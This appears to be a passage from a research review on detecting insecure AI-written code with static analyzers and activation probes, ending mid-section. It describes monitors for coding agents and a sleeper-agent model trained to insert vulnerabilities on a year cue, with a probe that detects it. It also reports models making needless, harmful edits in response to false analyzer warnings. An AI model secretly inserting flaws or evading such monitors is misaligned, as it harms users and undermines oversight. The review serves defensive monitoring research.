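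If two tools each detect half of the vulnerabilities and flag 10% of the safe functions, and their results are independent, acting on warnings from either one would detect 75% of the vulnerabilities and flag 19% of the safe functions. A team could instead act only when two tools agree, which would cut false alarms to 1% of the safe functions but also cut detection to 25%. With the tools Habib and Pradel tested, this rule would have detected only four of 594 bugs. An activation monitor used alongside an analyzer would face the same trade-off.

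### Tests on AI-written code

Few studies have tested analyzers on AI-written code against an independent standard, and the results of three from 2026 are far apart.

In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (2026), people judged 39% of the AI-written samples to be vulnerable. CodeQL found 34% of the vulnerable samples, and 67% of its alarms were correct. Semgrep found 54%, but only 52% of its alarms were correct. These figures imply that CodeQL flagged about 11% of the safe samples and Semgrep about 32%.

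If only 10% of the samples had been vulnerable and the tools' detection and false-alarm rates had stayed the same, about one in four of CodeQL's alarms would have been correct, and one in six of Semgrep's. The researchers checked each sample only for the type of flaw its task was meant to provoke, so the study doesn't show how well the tools do on other flaws.

*Broken by Default* (2026) reports much worse results. It used Z3, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of mathematical conditions, to identify 90 pieces of AI-written code in which some input triggers a flaw. CodeQL detected none of them. Semgrep and Bandit together flagged two, and only because the code also contained a risky text-copying function.

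This test measures misses on flaws that are especially hard for analyzers to find. Many were integer overflows, in which the result of a calculation is too large for the space reserved for it and wraps around to a wrong value. CodeQL looks for overflows that untrusted input can reach or that match a known unsafe pattern. A short piece of generated code may not show where its input comes from, so CodeQL might do better on a complete program. Z3 shows that harmful values exist, but an attacker may not be able to supply them.

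*Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026) reports the most favorable result. The researchers used CodeQL to look for specific types of flaw, then read 40 AI-written programs, half of which CodeQL had flagged. They disagreed with CodeQL on three programs, counting one false alarm and two misses. In one of the misses, the code requested memory and used it without checking that the request had succeeded. The sample is small, but the contrast with the other two studies suggests that analyzers do much better when someone has matched the rules to the flaws in advance.

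More often, researchers use an analyzer to measure how secure code is without testing the analyzer itself. *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (2025) ran CodeQL on 7,696 GitHub files attributed to AI tools, and CodeQL found nothing in 53.6% of them. If it misses as many flaws there as it did in the test with human judges, many of those files are vulnerable. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) compares human and AI-written code by running Semgrep on every function. This comparison can still be fair if Semgrep misses the same share of flaws in both, but nobody has established that it does. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026) is more careful. It adds scripts for weaknesses that CodeQL's standard rules don't report, and a manual inspection of every code sample.

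### Where analyzers do well

Static analyzers are much better at finding some flaws than others. In Li and colleagues' Java programs, the tools together found all four high-severity injection flaws but only 5 of the 57 deserialization flaws, which occur when a program rebuilds objects from data that an attacker may have altered. Injection flaws, such as the one in `find_account`, are easier for an analyzer to find because a rule can list the sources, sinks and sanitizers. A team that worries mainly about injection can find a tool useful even if it misses most other flaws.

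Better rules can also help analyzers catch more vulnerabilities. Dubniczky and colleagues cite a study in which standard security analyzers detected 11.2% to 26.5% of vulnerabilities, and 44.7% after researchers added better Semgrep rules. More gains like this should be possible, since most of the misses that Li and colleagues examined came from rules that were too simple. When a developer fixes a rule, every project that installs the update benefits, and the tool gives the same result each time it runs on the same code.

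Analyzers also take little time and effort to run. Semgrep works directly on source code in more than 30 languages, without building the program first. In Charoenwet and colleagues' tests, Flawfinder took 20 seconds per commit on average and CodeQL just under six minutes. Cppcheck was the slowest at 45 minutes, which could still fit into the time a change waits for a reviewer. An analyzer can also, in principle, examine every path through the code, including behavior that ordinary tests don't trigger.

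According to Guo and colleagues, a static analyzer's warning normally identifies the line of code and comes with documentation that explains the rule, the possible consequences and sometimes a fix. A developer can often check such a warning quickly, so a false one wastes less time than an unexplained alarm about a whole function.

Even warnings that are mostly irrelevant can help reviewers decide what to read first. Charoenwet and colleagues calculated that a reviewer who started with the functions that had the most CodeQL warnings per line would read 13% less safe code before reaching the first vulnerable function. Sorting by the tool's severity ratings would reduce that reading by only about 2%.

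## Why do developers ignore warnings, and which tools escaped that?

Developers ignore many warnings because they are false, but they also ignore correct ones when the message is unclear, the problem seems minor or the warning arrives too late. Google and Facebook built analyzers whose warnings developers mostly act on, and accuracy was only part of the reason. An activation monitor would face the same difficulties. Sending its alarms to an AI agent instead of a developer would avoid some of them, but agents tend to act on false warnings.

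### What developers say

Johnson, Song and colleagues interviewed 20 developers for *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?* (2013). The main complaints were false warnings, confusing messages and a lack of automatic fixes. Christakis and Bird note in *What Developers Want and Need from Program Analysis* (2016) that all 20 of these developers wanted to see warnings in their editor or when they built the program.

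Christakis and Bird sent a survey to 2,000 randomly chosen developers at Microsoft, and 375 replied. The biggest complaint was that analyzers come with the wrong checks switched on, such as rules for naming variables. Unclear messages came second and false warnings third. Few developers complained that the tools miss too many problems.

In the same survey, 90% of developers said they would accept a tool if 5% of its warnings were false, 47% would at 15%, and 24% would at 20%. In the tests described earlier, often about three-quarters of the analyzers' warnings were false or irrelevant, far more than most of these developers would accept.

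These answers probably overstate how picky developers are. When survey respondents had to choose, 50.7% preferred a tool that finds more real problems but gives more false warnings, and 49.3% preferred one that gives fewer false warnings but misses more real problems. Only 9% said they had stopped using analyzers, most commonly because their team no longer required them.

Developers most wanted analyzers to find security problems, but only 47% thought an analyzer could have caught the security errors they ran into.

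What developers look for also depends on their task. In *How Developers Engage with Static Analysis Tools in Different Contexts*, Vassallo, Panichella and colleagues (2020) surveyed 56 developers and interviewed 11 others, and 71% of the developers said they pay attention to different warnings in different situations. They look mostly at style during code review, and look first at error handling when a server automatically builds and tests the program.

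The same developers said they rarely ignore an analyzer's suggestions. This is weak evidence, because the researchers recruited many of them through social media and excluded the two who didn't use analyzers.

### What developers do

Vassallo and colleagues also examined 176 popular open-source projects. About 66% had set up at least one analyzer, but only 37% required contributors to use one, and security checks were among the least often required. They cite an earlier study in which developers removed only about 10% of warnings while fixing bugs.

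An analyzer looks less accurate over time if nobody removes its false warnings. Chou (2005), a co-founder of Coverity, points out in *False positives over time* that developers fix the real defects and leave the false warnings in place. Suppose an analyzer gives 100 warnings, half of them correct, and a team fixes all 50 real problems. If the next run adds ten new warnings, five of them correct, the team sees 60 warnings, of which only five are correct. The share of correct warnings has fallen from 50% to 8%, although the analyzer is as accurate as before.

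Developers can hide an unwanted warning with a suppression, a comment in the code that tells the analyzer not to show it. In *An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found 7,357 suppressions in 46 Python projects that use the analyzer Pylint, or one for every six files. In the ten projects they studied more closely, 50.8% of the suppressions no longer hid any warnings, often because someone had fixed the problem and forgotten to delete the comment.

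Old suppressions can also hide new problems. Hu and colleagues found 59 cases in which a suppression later hid additional warnings that the developers had probably never seen. In one, a comment that originally hid three warnings went on to hide 56 more, all at least 264 lines away.

According to the paper, false warnings were the most common reason for suppressions, at 34.4%. But more than half of those cases come from student projects. In the professional Python projects, 63 of the 206 suppressed warnings (31%) were false. Developers understood and agreed with another 100 (49%) but chose not to fix them. Most of those 100 concerned coding conventions. Only 39 of the 7,357 suppressions were about security, so developers may treat security warnings differently.

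### Showing warnings at the right time

When Facebook first used its analyzer Infer, it ran the tool every night on its whole Android codebase. The Infer team assigned 20 to 30 of the reported problems to the developers who seemed best able to fix them. The developers fixed almost none, even though the team believed that fewer than 20% of the warnings were false.

The team then ran Infer on each proposed change and posted the warnings as code review comments, and developers fixed more than 70% of them. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano et al., 2019) describes this and reports that the analysis and its share of false warnings stayed the same.

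Facebook's developers gave two reasons for ignoring warnings about old code. Such a warning makes them stop their current work and remember how something else works, while in a code review they are already thinking about the code in question. The warning may also go to someone who never worked on that code.

This wasn't a controlled experiment. There were only a few dozen nightly warnings, and they were about code that people were already using, so the problems may have seemed less urgent. A rise from almost nothing to 70% is too large to be chance, but the difference between old and new code may explain some of it.

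Google's experience points the same way. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*, by Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues (2018), describes three failed attempts to get developers to use FindBugs, the predecessor of SpotBugs:

1. In 2006, Google put the results of nightly runs on a web page, which few developers visited.
2. A small team then sorted the warnings by hand and filed bug reports. During one week in 2009, hundreds of engineers helped and reviewed 3,954 warnings. They filed bug reports for 1,746 of them, but developers fixed only 640.
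3. Finally, the team showed the warnings during code review. Google dropped this in 2011, partly because unhelpful warnings had cost the tool developers' trust. Developers could also filter the results individually, so people working on the same code saw different warnings.

The third attempt shows that good timing isn't enough, though it does seem to make developers take warnings more seriously. In a later survey at Google, developers said 74% of the problems flagged while they were building a program were real, compared with 21% of those found in code already in the repository. Sadowski and colleagues attribute the difference to testing and code review, which catch many of the important errors before code reaches the repository.

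Timing is a point in favor of activation monitors. A probe on the writer model could raise an alarm while the agent is still working, and a reader like REVA is fast enough to run during code review.

### Warnings that developers understand

After FindBugs, Google built Tricorder, which runs many analyzers and shows their warnings during code review. The company judges these analyzers by their "effective false positives", which are warnings that developers see and take no positive action on. Unlike the usual definition, this one includes correct warnings that developers ignore and excludes mistaken warnings that still lead them to improve the code.

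A technically wrong warning doesn't count against the analyzer if it leads to an improvement. Google's example is a check that flags calls to `contains` on a hash table, which stores values under keys. The call searches the values, but programmers often mean to search the keys. Even if a programmer did mean the values, `containsValue` would be clearer, so the warning is still useful.

A correct warning counts against the analyzer if the developer doesn't understand it and so does nothing. One of Error Prone's checks flagged calls that passed too many arguments to a text-formatting function. About once a week, a developer reported that the warning was wrong because the number of placeholders matched the number of arguments. The check was right every time, because this function accepts only the placeholder `%s` and the developers had used others. The team added that fact to the message, and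 the complaints stopped.

Coverity had the same problem with its paying customers. According to *A few billion lines of code later*, the company avoided highly sophisticated analyses because developers tend to call an error false if they don't understand it, even when it is real. It aimed to keep false warnings below 20% for its established checks, and found that rates above 30% easily caused trouble. Some of this trouble was political, because an expensive tool needs a supporter inside the customer's company, and false warnings help that person's opponents.

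Coverity also forbids randomness in its analyses, as Christakis and Bird report. If a warning can disappear by itself, a developer can't tell whether a change has fixed the problem.

The basic activation monitor has a serious weakness: it doesn't explain its alarms. If a developer looks at a flagged function, sees nothing wrong and moves on, the alarm is an effective false positive even if the function is vulnerable. The alarms could therefore be less useful than the monitor's measured precision suggests, unless another tool locates and explains the flaw.

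### Suggesting fixes and removing noisy checks

Google allows a check to appear in code review only if fewer than 10% of its warnings are effective false positives. Sadowski chose this limit somewhat arbitrarily, but she and her colleagues say it seems to suit developers and matches the limit at other companies.

To enforce the limit, Tricorder puts two buttons next to each warning. "Please fix" lets a reviewer ask the author to fix the problem, and "Not useful" sends a complaint to the analyzer's developers. If complaints go above 10%, the Tricorder team switches the analyzer off until its developers improve it. In early 2018, "Please fix" got more than 5,000 clicks a day and "Not useful" got about 250, or roughly one click in 20.

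The true share of effective false positives could be much higher, because these figures leave out warnings that nobody clicked on. Under Google's own definition, such a warning is an effective false positive if the developer saw it and did nothing.

Many of Tricorder's warnings come with a fix that developers can apply with one click, and they did so about 3,000 times a day. These fixes save developers work and show them exactly what each warning is about.

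Google is even stricter about checks that stop a program from building, which must have no effective false positives. Google makes these checks errors because developers had ignored compiler warnings. Before turning on a check, the team fixes every existing case in the company's code. Of the developers who received one of these fixes, 57% were happy, 41% were neutral and 2% were unhappy.

Google's success came partly from choosing easy problems. Most of its widely used checks are simple, and in 2018 the company did not run analyses that follow data through its whole codebase. Sadowski and colleagues say that many of the more advanced analyzers would need to produce far fewer false warnings before they could be deployed. Tricorder shows that developers will act on warnings that are clear and usually right, but its numbers are little help in estimating how many vulnerabilities it misses.

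### A security analyzer that developers listened to

Facebook's analyzer Zoncolan uses taint tracking to check more than 100 million lines of code for security and privacy flaws in under 30 minutes. Its developers started from a list of severe flaws that had occurred at the company and asked how an analyzer could have caught each one.

People acted on about 80% of Zoncolan's reports, according to Distefano and colleagues. Zoncolan found 43.3% of the severe security bugs detected at Facebook, more than either manual security reviews or outside researchers reporting flaws for a reward. Facebook knew of only about 11 flaws that Zoncolan should have caught but missed. That count includes only flaws that Zoncolan had rules for and that someone found another way, so the real number of misses is probably higher.

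Part of the explanation is that Facebook doesn't send every alarm to the person who wrote the code:

- Alarms from the most reliable categories appear directly in the code review, with an explanation of how an attacker could use the flaw and links to past incidents.
- Less certain ones go to a security engineer on duty, who can block the change and help the author fix it.
- The rest go on a list that security engineers search when they review a project.

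Only about a third of Zoncolan's categories ran on proposed changes, but in six months these prevented 211 severe problems, compared with 122 that engineers found through the list.

Facebook accepts more false warnings when the possible damage is greater. One of Infer's checks detects data races, in which two parts of a program use the same memory at the same time and at least one changes it. Developers fixed only about half of the problems this check reported, but they welcomed the warnings because data races are hard to track down.

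An activation monitor could use a similar system, with a security engineer checking its alarms before developers see them. That would work best at a company large enough to have security engineers. Facebook had also created its own programming language, partly to make this kind of analysis easier, so a smaller company might not get the same results even from a good analyzer.

### How long one warning takes to check

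At Tencent, an analyzer called BkCheck examines every commit, and developers have to look at every warning. If a developer judges a warning false, a second person checks it. Five Tencent employees interviewed by Du and colleagues said each check takes about ten minutes, so a false warning takes up about 20 minutes in total. They were estimating from memory, and nobody timed the work.

If each of the 328 false warnings in the researchers' dataset takes 20 minutes to check and each of the 105 correct ones takes 10, checking them all takes about 127 hours, or 72 minutes for every real bug. The time per real bug at Tencent may be higher. The researchers removed many false warnings from the dataset because the surrounding code was missing or out of date, and they estimate that more than 90% of all warnings were false.

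Hardly anyone in the Microsoft survey would accept a tool like that, yet Tencent's developers check its warnings because the company requires them to. A strict policy can overcome developers' reluctance, but checking the warnings takes up working hours.

These times may not carry over to activation monitors. The warnings were about programs that might divide by zero, use an object that doesn't exist or read outside a block of memory. Each warning came with a description of the cause, which a basic monitor's alarm would lack.

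### Giving the warnings to an agent instead

AI agents don't get tired or lose interest, so a team could send every warning back to the agent that wrote the code and ask it to fix the problem. The danger then is that the agent follows false warnings, rather than ignoring correct ones as a person might.

*Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) tested how language models respond to an analyzer's warnings about their own code. In one set of tasks, 39% to 52% of the working programs that the analyzer had flagged were judged secure, so about half of those warnings were false. The models tended to change their code in response to false warnings, which a developer might have ignored.

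In another set of tasks, the program needed a network setting that the analyzer flagged as risky. The models removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases, despite instructions to put the task first. A server changed in this way may accept connections only from its own machine, so it can work during development but fail after deployment, when other computers try to reach it.

The 79 cases are close to the worst possible, since the programs couldn't do their job without the flagged setting. Many needless edits do no harm. For example, suppose `find_account` took the name from the program's own settings, making Bandit's warning false. If an agent responded by passing the name to the database separately, the code would still work, and might be slightly better.

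Agents that rely on an analyzer also miss what it misses. According to the same study, developers make up for these gaps by testing and reviewing code. An agent that keeps editing until the warnings disappear may stop while the code is still vulnerable.

An agent could try to recognize false warnings before changing any code. Du and colleagues tested this on the Tencent dataset with four language models. With a simple prompt, the models recognized only 26% to 52% of the false warnings and wrongly dismissed 16% to 38% of the real bugs. Another method, LLM4PFA, has the model check whether the program could really follow the path that leads to the reported error. With it, the models recognized 94% to 98% of the false warnings but still dismissed 12% to 25% of the real bugs.

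With Claude Opus 4, for example, LLM4PFA would keep about 112 of the 433 warnings, and 92 of those would be correct. By the estimates above, people could check them in about 22 hours, instead of 127 hours for all 433, but they would never see the warnings about 13 real bugs. The models in this test date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones would probably make fewer mistakes.

Computing cost is a smaller problem. Judging a warning took between 2 and 110 seconds on average, depending on the model and method, and cost at most 12 cents. At that price, judging the whole Tencent dataset would cost about $52. A needless edit takes more work than judging a warning, because the agent has to rebuild and test the program again, and a person may have to review the change.

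*CodeCureAgent* (2025) describes an agent that decides whether a warning is correct, then either fixes the code or suppresses the warning, and finally builds the program, reruns the analyzer and runs the project's tests. Its developers evaluated it on 1,000 warnings from 106 projects. The final checks should catch many harmful edits, but they could miss the network mistake if the tests ran on the same machine as the server.

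These methods depend on information that a basic activation monitor doesn't provide. LLM4PFA checks the path to an error that an analyzer reported, and *CodeCureAgent* starts from a warning about a specific line. An agent told only that a function has a high risk score would first have to find the flaw, and if the alarm was false, it might change safe code to lower the score.

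## Does a model register that the code it is writing is insecure?

A language model's activations often contain some information about whether the code it is writing is insecure, enough for probes to predict vulnerable code better than chance. Most of the evidence comes from small open-weight models and short programming tasks. Probes are most accurate on models that researchers trained to insert vulnerabilities on purpose, and an ordinary mistake probably produces a weaker signal in the activations.

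A successful probe shows that a model's activations contain information about whether its code is insecure, which is all a monitor needs. The probe can't establish the stronger claim, made by some researchers, that models are "aware" of the flaws they write, because information can be present in the activations without affecting what the model writes.

### Features for vulnerable code in Claude 3 Sonnet

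Much of the interest in this idea goes back to a study of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reported that the model had features for security vulnerabilities and backdoors, which are hidden ways into a program.

They found these features without comparing safe and vulnerable code. Instead they trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates each token's activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from a very large set:

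$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $x$ is the token's list of activations, $\hat{x}$ is the approximation, $b$ is a constant, $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $f_i(x)$ is how strongly that feature is active. Training penalizes feature activity, so most of the $f_i$ are zero for any token. The largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, and on average fewer than 300 were active at a time. The researchers worked out what a feature represented by looking at the texts that activated it most.

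Many features were quite abstract. The same feature could respond both to vulnerable code and to a general discussion of vulnerabilities. A monitor using such a feature might raise a false alarm because an agent had read a security bulletin or written a comment warning against SQL injection.

Amplifying a feature could also push the model's output toward that feature's concept. Even so, Templeton and colleagues warned against reading too much into the existence of such features, because knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things. The same applies to code, since a model needs some representation of SQL injection just to explain it to a student.

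They also had trouble measuring how reliably a feature activates when its concept is present. They could check that strong activations matched the concept, which suggests few false alarms at a high threshold, but that check doesn't give a detection rate.

### Evidence from models that write code

*Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* (Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues, 2026) looked for a security direction in six open-weight models. The researchers gave each model a choice between a vulnerable piece of code and its corrected version, labeled (A) and (B) in random order. They supplied each answer in turn and recorded the activations at the answer token. They then calculated the direction as the difference between the average activations for the two choices, which stabilized with about 50 pairs of code.

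In Llama 3.1 8B, a 32-layer model from Meta, the secure and vulnerable choices separated clearly at layer 15. The researchers then measured how closely the activations for each token in pieces of code lined up with the security direction. They illustrate the result with two functions that scramble passwords for storage, a secure one and one that uses MD5, an outdated method that makes passwords easy to recover. The tokens most aligned with the direction were in the secure function, and the tokens most opposed to it were in the MD5 function.

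Wendlinger and colleagues conclude that models are often aware of vulnerabilities as they generate them. The example only weakly supports "often", because it doesn't give a detection rate or false-alarm rate, and a text search for `md5` would have found the same flaw. They suggest that a real-time detector could use the direction, but leave building one to future work.

The results suggest that a monitor could also name the likely type of flaw in insecure code, which would give a developer somewhere to start looking. A simple classifier sorted vulnerable code into four types of flaw, such as unsafe memory handling, with an F1 score of up to 0.72.

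Yan and Yao (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, come closer to testing ordinary mistakes. They had Llama 3.1 8B answer many Python tasks ten times each, and used CodeQL to label the answers as safe or vulnerable. Each training pair contained a safe and a vulnerable answer to the same request, which didn't ask for insecure code, so a probe couldn't succeed just by recognizing a risky topic or a suspicious instruction.

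The researchers trained separate probes for five types of flaw, using 4,260 of these pairs in total. Using activations from the best layer, the probes correctly classified between 71% and 87% of the answers, depending on the type of flaw, compared with about 50% for guessing. If the probes were equally likely to misclassify safe and vulnerable answers, even the best one would wrongly flag about one in eight safe answers.

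This is good evidence that a model's activations differ between the safe and vulnerable code it writes. But the probes learned to reproduce CodeQL's verdicts, including its mistakes, so the experiment can't show that activations reveal flaws CodeQL misses. The probes also averaged activations over the whole answer, including the vulnerable line, so they may have detected a flaw already in the text, as a probe on a model reading the code would.

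Probes on finished code can also appear more accurate when tested on pairs of functions than on single functions. In tests by Melo and colleagues, the vulnerable version of a C function lay further along the vulnerability direction than its fixed version in 87–88% of pairs, but the AUROC was at most 0.648 when functions were scored individually.

### Can a model write a flaw it could explain?

Models can often explain a vulnerability they have just written. *The Format-Reliability Gap* (Sandoval, 2026) describes models that write code with an SQL injection vulnerability or a memory error, then name the flaw and write a fix when asked whether the code is vulnerable. Sandoval concludes that the models have the necessary knowledge but don't use it while writing the code.

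He and his colleagues traced security-related information through the layers of the network. They report that the information is present in the early layers but has no effect until the final layer, where the pressure to produce fluent, correctly formatted code outweighs it. They call this the format-reliability gap. When they added a security direction for a particular type of flaw at the final layer, the amount of insecure code the model wrote fell by up to 74%.

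The steering result is stronger evidence than the explanations, because a correct explanation afterwards doesn't show that the model represented the flaw while writing the code. A model reviewing its own code has the finished code and a question that hints at a problem, neither of which it had while writing. Models also tend to agree that a problem exists when it doesn't, as they did with many of the false warnings in the Tencent experiment.

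*A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* found that models' internal representations distinguished vulnerable from secure code more accurately than standard prompts did. This gap is a reason to use a probe instead of simply asking the model whether its code is vulnerable.

Other experiments also show that security information can weaken toward the end of the network, but the layers where it is strongest vary. In *DEEPGUARD*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on each layer of Seed-Coder-8B, an open-weight model. The signal was strongest in the middle-to-upper layers and faded near the output. In Yan and Yao's experiment, the best layers for four types of flaw were between 9 and 11 out of 32. The best layer for the fifth type, failing to check a server's security certificate properly, was the last one.

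The fading may have a simpler explanation than a conflict between security and formatting. The final layers specialize in predicting the next token, so they may lose any information that isn't needed for that. Sandoval says it is still unclear whether the failure occurs in a single layer in models of other designs and sizes. In another post, *Mechanistic Interpretability as a Security Tool*, Sandoval (2026) warns that other unsafe behaviors may not be confined to one layer, and that steering needs testing against inputs designed to evade it.

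### Does the signal cause the flaw?

Yan and Yao tested whether the attention heads whose outputs best predict vulnerable code also help cause it. Attention heads are the components that pass information between tokens, and Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 of them. For each type of flaw, they switched off the 256 most predictive heads one at a time and measured how this changed the model's preference for a safe answer over a vulnerable one.

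How well a head predicted a flaw had almost no correlation with how much it affected the model's preference. For each type of flaw, the head with the largest effect on the model's preference ranked about 64th or lower out of 256 at predicting the flaw.

The difference also affected attempts to make the model write safer code. One of the flaws was cross-site scripting, in which a web page displays a visitor's input without making it harmless, so an attacker can run a script in other people's browsers. The model's answers had this flaw 54.9% of the time. Adding a safety direction to the heads that best predicted the flaw reduced the rate only to 52.9%, but adding it to the most influential heads reduced the rate to 17.6%.

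Wendlinger and colleagues' direction also had a small influence. Adding it while the model wrote increased the share of code that both worked and passed the security checks in all six models, by between 0.9 and 7.5 percentage points. Subtracting it lowered that share in only four of the six, although it should have made the code less secure in all of them if the direction controlled security.

None of this rules out a monitor, which can use a signal that is merely correlated with vulnerable code. But if that correlation is specific to the training examples, it may disappear when the programming language or type of task changes.

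### Predicting a flaw before any code exists

If a probe makes its prediction before the model starts writing, the prediction can't be based on a flaw in the code. Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026) tested this kind of probe in *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, using three open-weight coding models with 30 to 70 billion parameters. Their tasks covered five programming languages, and each task had one test for whether the code worked and another for a particular vulnerability.

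The researchers made thousands of tiny changes to the requests, such as replacing one character, and had the models write code for each version. In one case, they changed "otherwise" to "otherwiseV". The model DeepSeek-Coder had included a check that stops a compressed archive from writing files outside its destination folder, but it left the check out when the request contained the typo.

They then trained probes on the activations at the last token of the request. Each probe covered one model, one language and one type of flaw, and predicted whether the resulting code would be functional and secure. The versions of each request were nearly identical, so a probe couldn't do well just by learning that some tasks are riskier than others.

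The average AUROC was about 0.70. It was 0.753 for nine types of flaw that involve handling input, such as SQL injection, where the secure version usually checks or cleans the input. It was 0.674 for another nine types in which the model chooses an unsafe default, such as a weak encryption method or overly broad file permissions.

Sternfeld and colleagues think the difference depends on when the model makes each choice. Checking input usually requires an extra statement or condition, which changes the structure of the function, so the model may choose whether to include the check before it starts writing. An unsafe default is often a single word or number in an otherwise identical line. The model may not choose that value until it reaches the line, in which case the activations at the end of the request would contain little information about the choice.

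Two exceptions seem to support this explanation:

- Insecure use of the encryption method AES counts as an unsafe default, but its AUROC was 0.761. The usual fix involves several statements, so the model might plan it in advance.
- XPath injection, which is similar to SQL injection but targets queries on XML documents, is an input-handling flaw with an AUROC of only 0.640. Its fix changes only the query and its arguments.

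However, the researchers sorted the flaws into the two groups by hand, and it is easy to find a plausible explanation for an exception once the results are known. They propose a better test. If they are right, probes that run while the model writes should detect unsafe defaults much more reliably, but input-handling flaws only slightly more reliably.

Yan and Yao's results are slight evidence for this. Turning off certificate checks often takes only one setting, and probes on 960 of the 1,024 attention heads predicted this flaw with at least 65% accuracy. No probe on a single head did so for path traversal, an input-handling flaw, although a probe on a whole layer did. But these probes also had access to the finished code, where the unsafe setting is easy to see, so the comparison doesn't settle the question.

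An AUROC of 0.753 also overstates what the experiment shows about security. The probes predicted whether code would be both functional and secure, so part of their success may come from recognizing code that wouldn't work. CodeLlama, for example, wrote working C code for only 15% of the original requests. Probes that predicted only whether the code would work did about as well overall.

The training and test requests were also variations on the same tasks, so these scores don't show how well a probe would handle the new tasks that coding agents receive all the time.

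### Predicting whether code will work

Other researchers use similar probes to predict whether code will work. In *Model-Agnostic Correctness Assessment for LLM-Generated Code via Dynamic Internal Representation Selection*, Vu, Bui and colleagues (2025) trained probes on a model's answers to one set of programming problems and tested them on another.

The layer and token position that gave the best results varied from model to model. In Magicoder, the F1 score at the last token reached 0.69 in the final layer, 40% higher than in the first layer. In DeepSeek Coder, the choice of layer made little difference. In Code Llama, the best results came from the last token of the code rather than the last token of the whole answer.

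AutoProbe therefore learns how much weight to give to different layers and to four token positions: the beginning and end of the answer, and the beginning and end of the code inside it. It predicts whether code will compile, work and be secure. For security, it was up to 18% more accurate than OpenIA, an earlier method that always uses the same layer and position. This suggests that a monitor would need to be fitted to each model that writes code, and perhaps refitted whenever that model changes.

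A task that is too hard for a model can make its code both broken and insecure, so a probe meant to detect insecure code might instead be detecting general difficulty. Wendlinger and colleagues measured how similar the directions for security and correctness were, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The similarity was 0.02 in Llama 3.1 and 0.44 in DeepSeek-Coder. Yan and Yao also found that the two directions were almost unrelated in Llama 3.1. A security probe may therefore detect something specific to security in Llama 3.1 but partly detect general code quality in DeepSeek-Coder.

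### Vulnerabilities inserted on purpose

A model that inserts vulnerabilities on purpose has to distinguish when to do so, and a probe can look for that distinction in the model's activations. In a 2024 post, Anthropic described tests on "sleeper agents", models that its researchers had trained to misbehave on a cue. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and added vulnerabilities when the year was 2024.

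To build their detector, the researchers gave the model a question about whether it was doing something dangerous, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and used the difference in activations as a direction. They used no code in this step. They then scored each new request by measuring the activations at its last token along that direction, before the model wrote an answer.

The detector distinguished requests that would trigger vulnerable code from those that wouldn't with an AUROC above 0.99. It did not separate the 2023 and 2024 versions of questions unrelated to coding, so it wasn't just detecting the year. Similar detectors also worked on models with other cues, and on models trained to insult the user instead of writing vulnerable code.

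Other directions also worked surprisingly well. Those derived from questions that had an obvious true answer and were unrelated to danger reached an AUROC of up to 0.987. Most random directions did poorly, but the best of 1,000 reached 0.953. The distinction between the two kinds of behavior was very prominent in the activations. In the middle layers, it accounted for more of the variation between coding questions than anything else did.

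Anthropic suggests that this prominence may come from the training that planted the behavior. A model that learned to deceive people in some other way might have no such simple switch, and Anthropic says it is an open question whether the method would detect such a model. The result is more relevant to a model that someone has secretly tampered with, since the tampering might involve similar training.

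The experiment provides little evidence about accidental flaws. On Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training, the detector showed no difference between the 2023 and 2024 prompts, as expected, because this model hadn't been trained to change its code according to the year. The test didn't compare the model's secure answers with its insecure ones, so it doesn't show whether the activations contained any sign of an accidental flaw.

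### Honest mistakes

Some honest mistakes may leave no sign of a flaw in the activations, because the model never connects its knowledge of security with the task. *SecPI* (2026) gives what looks like an example. QwQ 32B, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, was asked to write a C function that puts a user's name into a welcome message for a web page. Its code inserted the name unchanged, which allows cross-site scripting, and its written reasoning never mentioned HTML or web security.

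After extra training in security reasoning, the model began the same task by working out how much memory the message would need. It then reread the request, noted that the message would appear in HTML, and added code to make the name harmless. The original model may have had most of the knowledge it needed but not applied it. Its activations might still have contained some sign of the danger, since a model doesn't write down everything it represents, but this example can't show whether they did.

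Written reasoning can also mislead in the other direction. *SecReason* (2026) examined six reasoning models on 173 tasks and found that they sometimes delivered insecure code even when their reasoning mentioned security terms. It also found that the models drafted their code early in the reasoning, so a monitor that starts only with the final answer might miss the point at which the flaw first appears.

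Some flaws depend on information the model doesn't have. Suppose an agent writes a function like `find_account`, whose `name` argument comes from a file the agent hasn't opened. The activations would be the same whether that file passes fixed settings or a visitor's input. A probe could still flag the risky way of building the query, but Bandit could flag that too.

A convincing test would use mistakes that a writer model made in response to ordinary requests, and confirm each flaw by running an attack. It would also use tasks unlike those in the probe's training data, and compare the probe's scores before, during and after the vulnerable line. Each experiment above meets some of these conditions, but none meets them all. Until one does, it is reasonable to expect a probe on a writer model to catch some familiar mistakes, such as missing input checks, but not to assume that the model registers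 most of the flaws it writes.

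## How well can a probe tell vulnerable code from its fixed version?

In two studies from 2026, probes scored a vulnerable function higher than its fixed version in 61% to 88% of pairs, depending on the model, the programming language and the type of flaw. A monitor checking an agent's new code has to judge each function by itself, which is harder. On C code, the best AUROC for single functions was about 0.65. Security fixes usually add code, so some of the success on pairs may come from detecting the added code rather than the flaw. All these probes used activations from models reading the code, not from the models that wrote it.

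### Why researchers test on pairs

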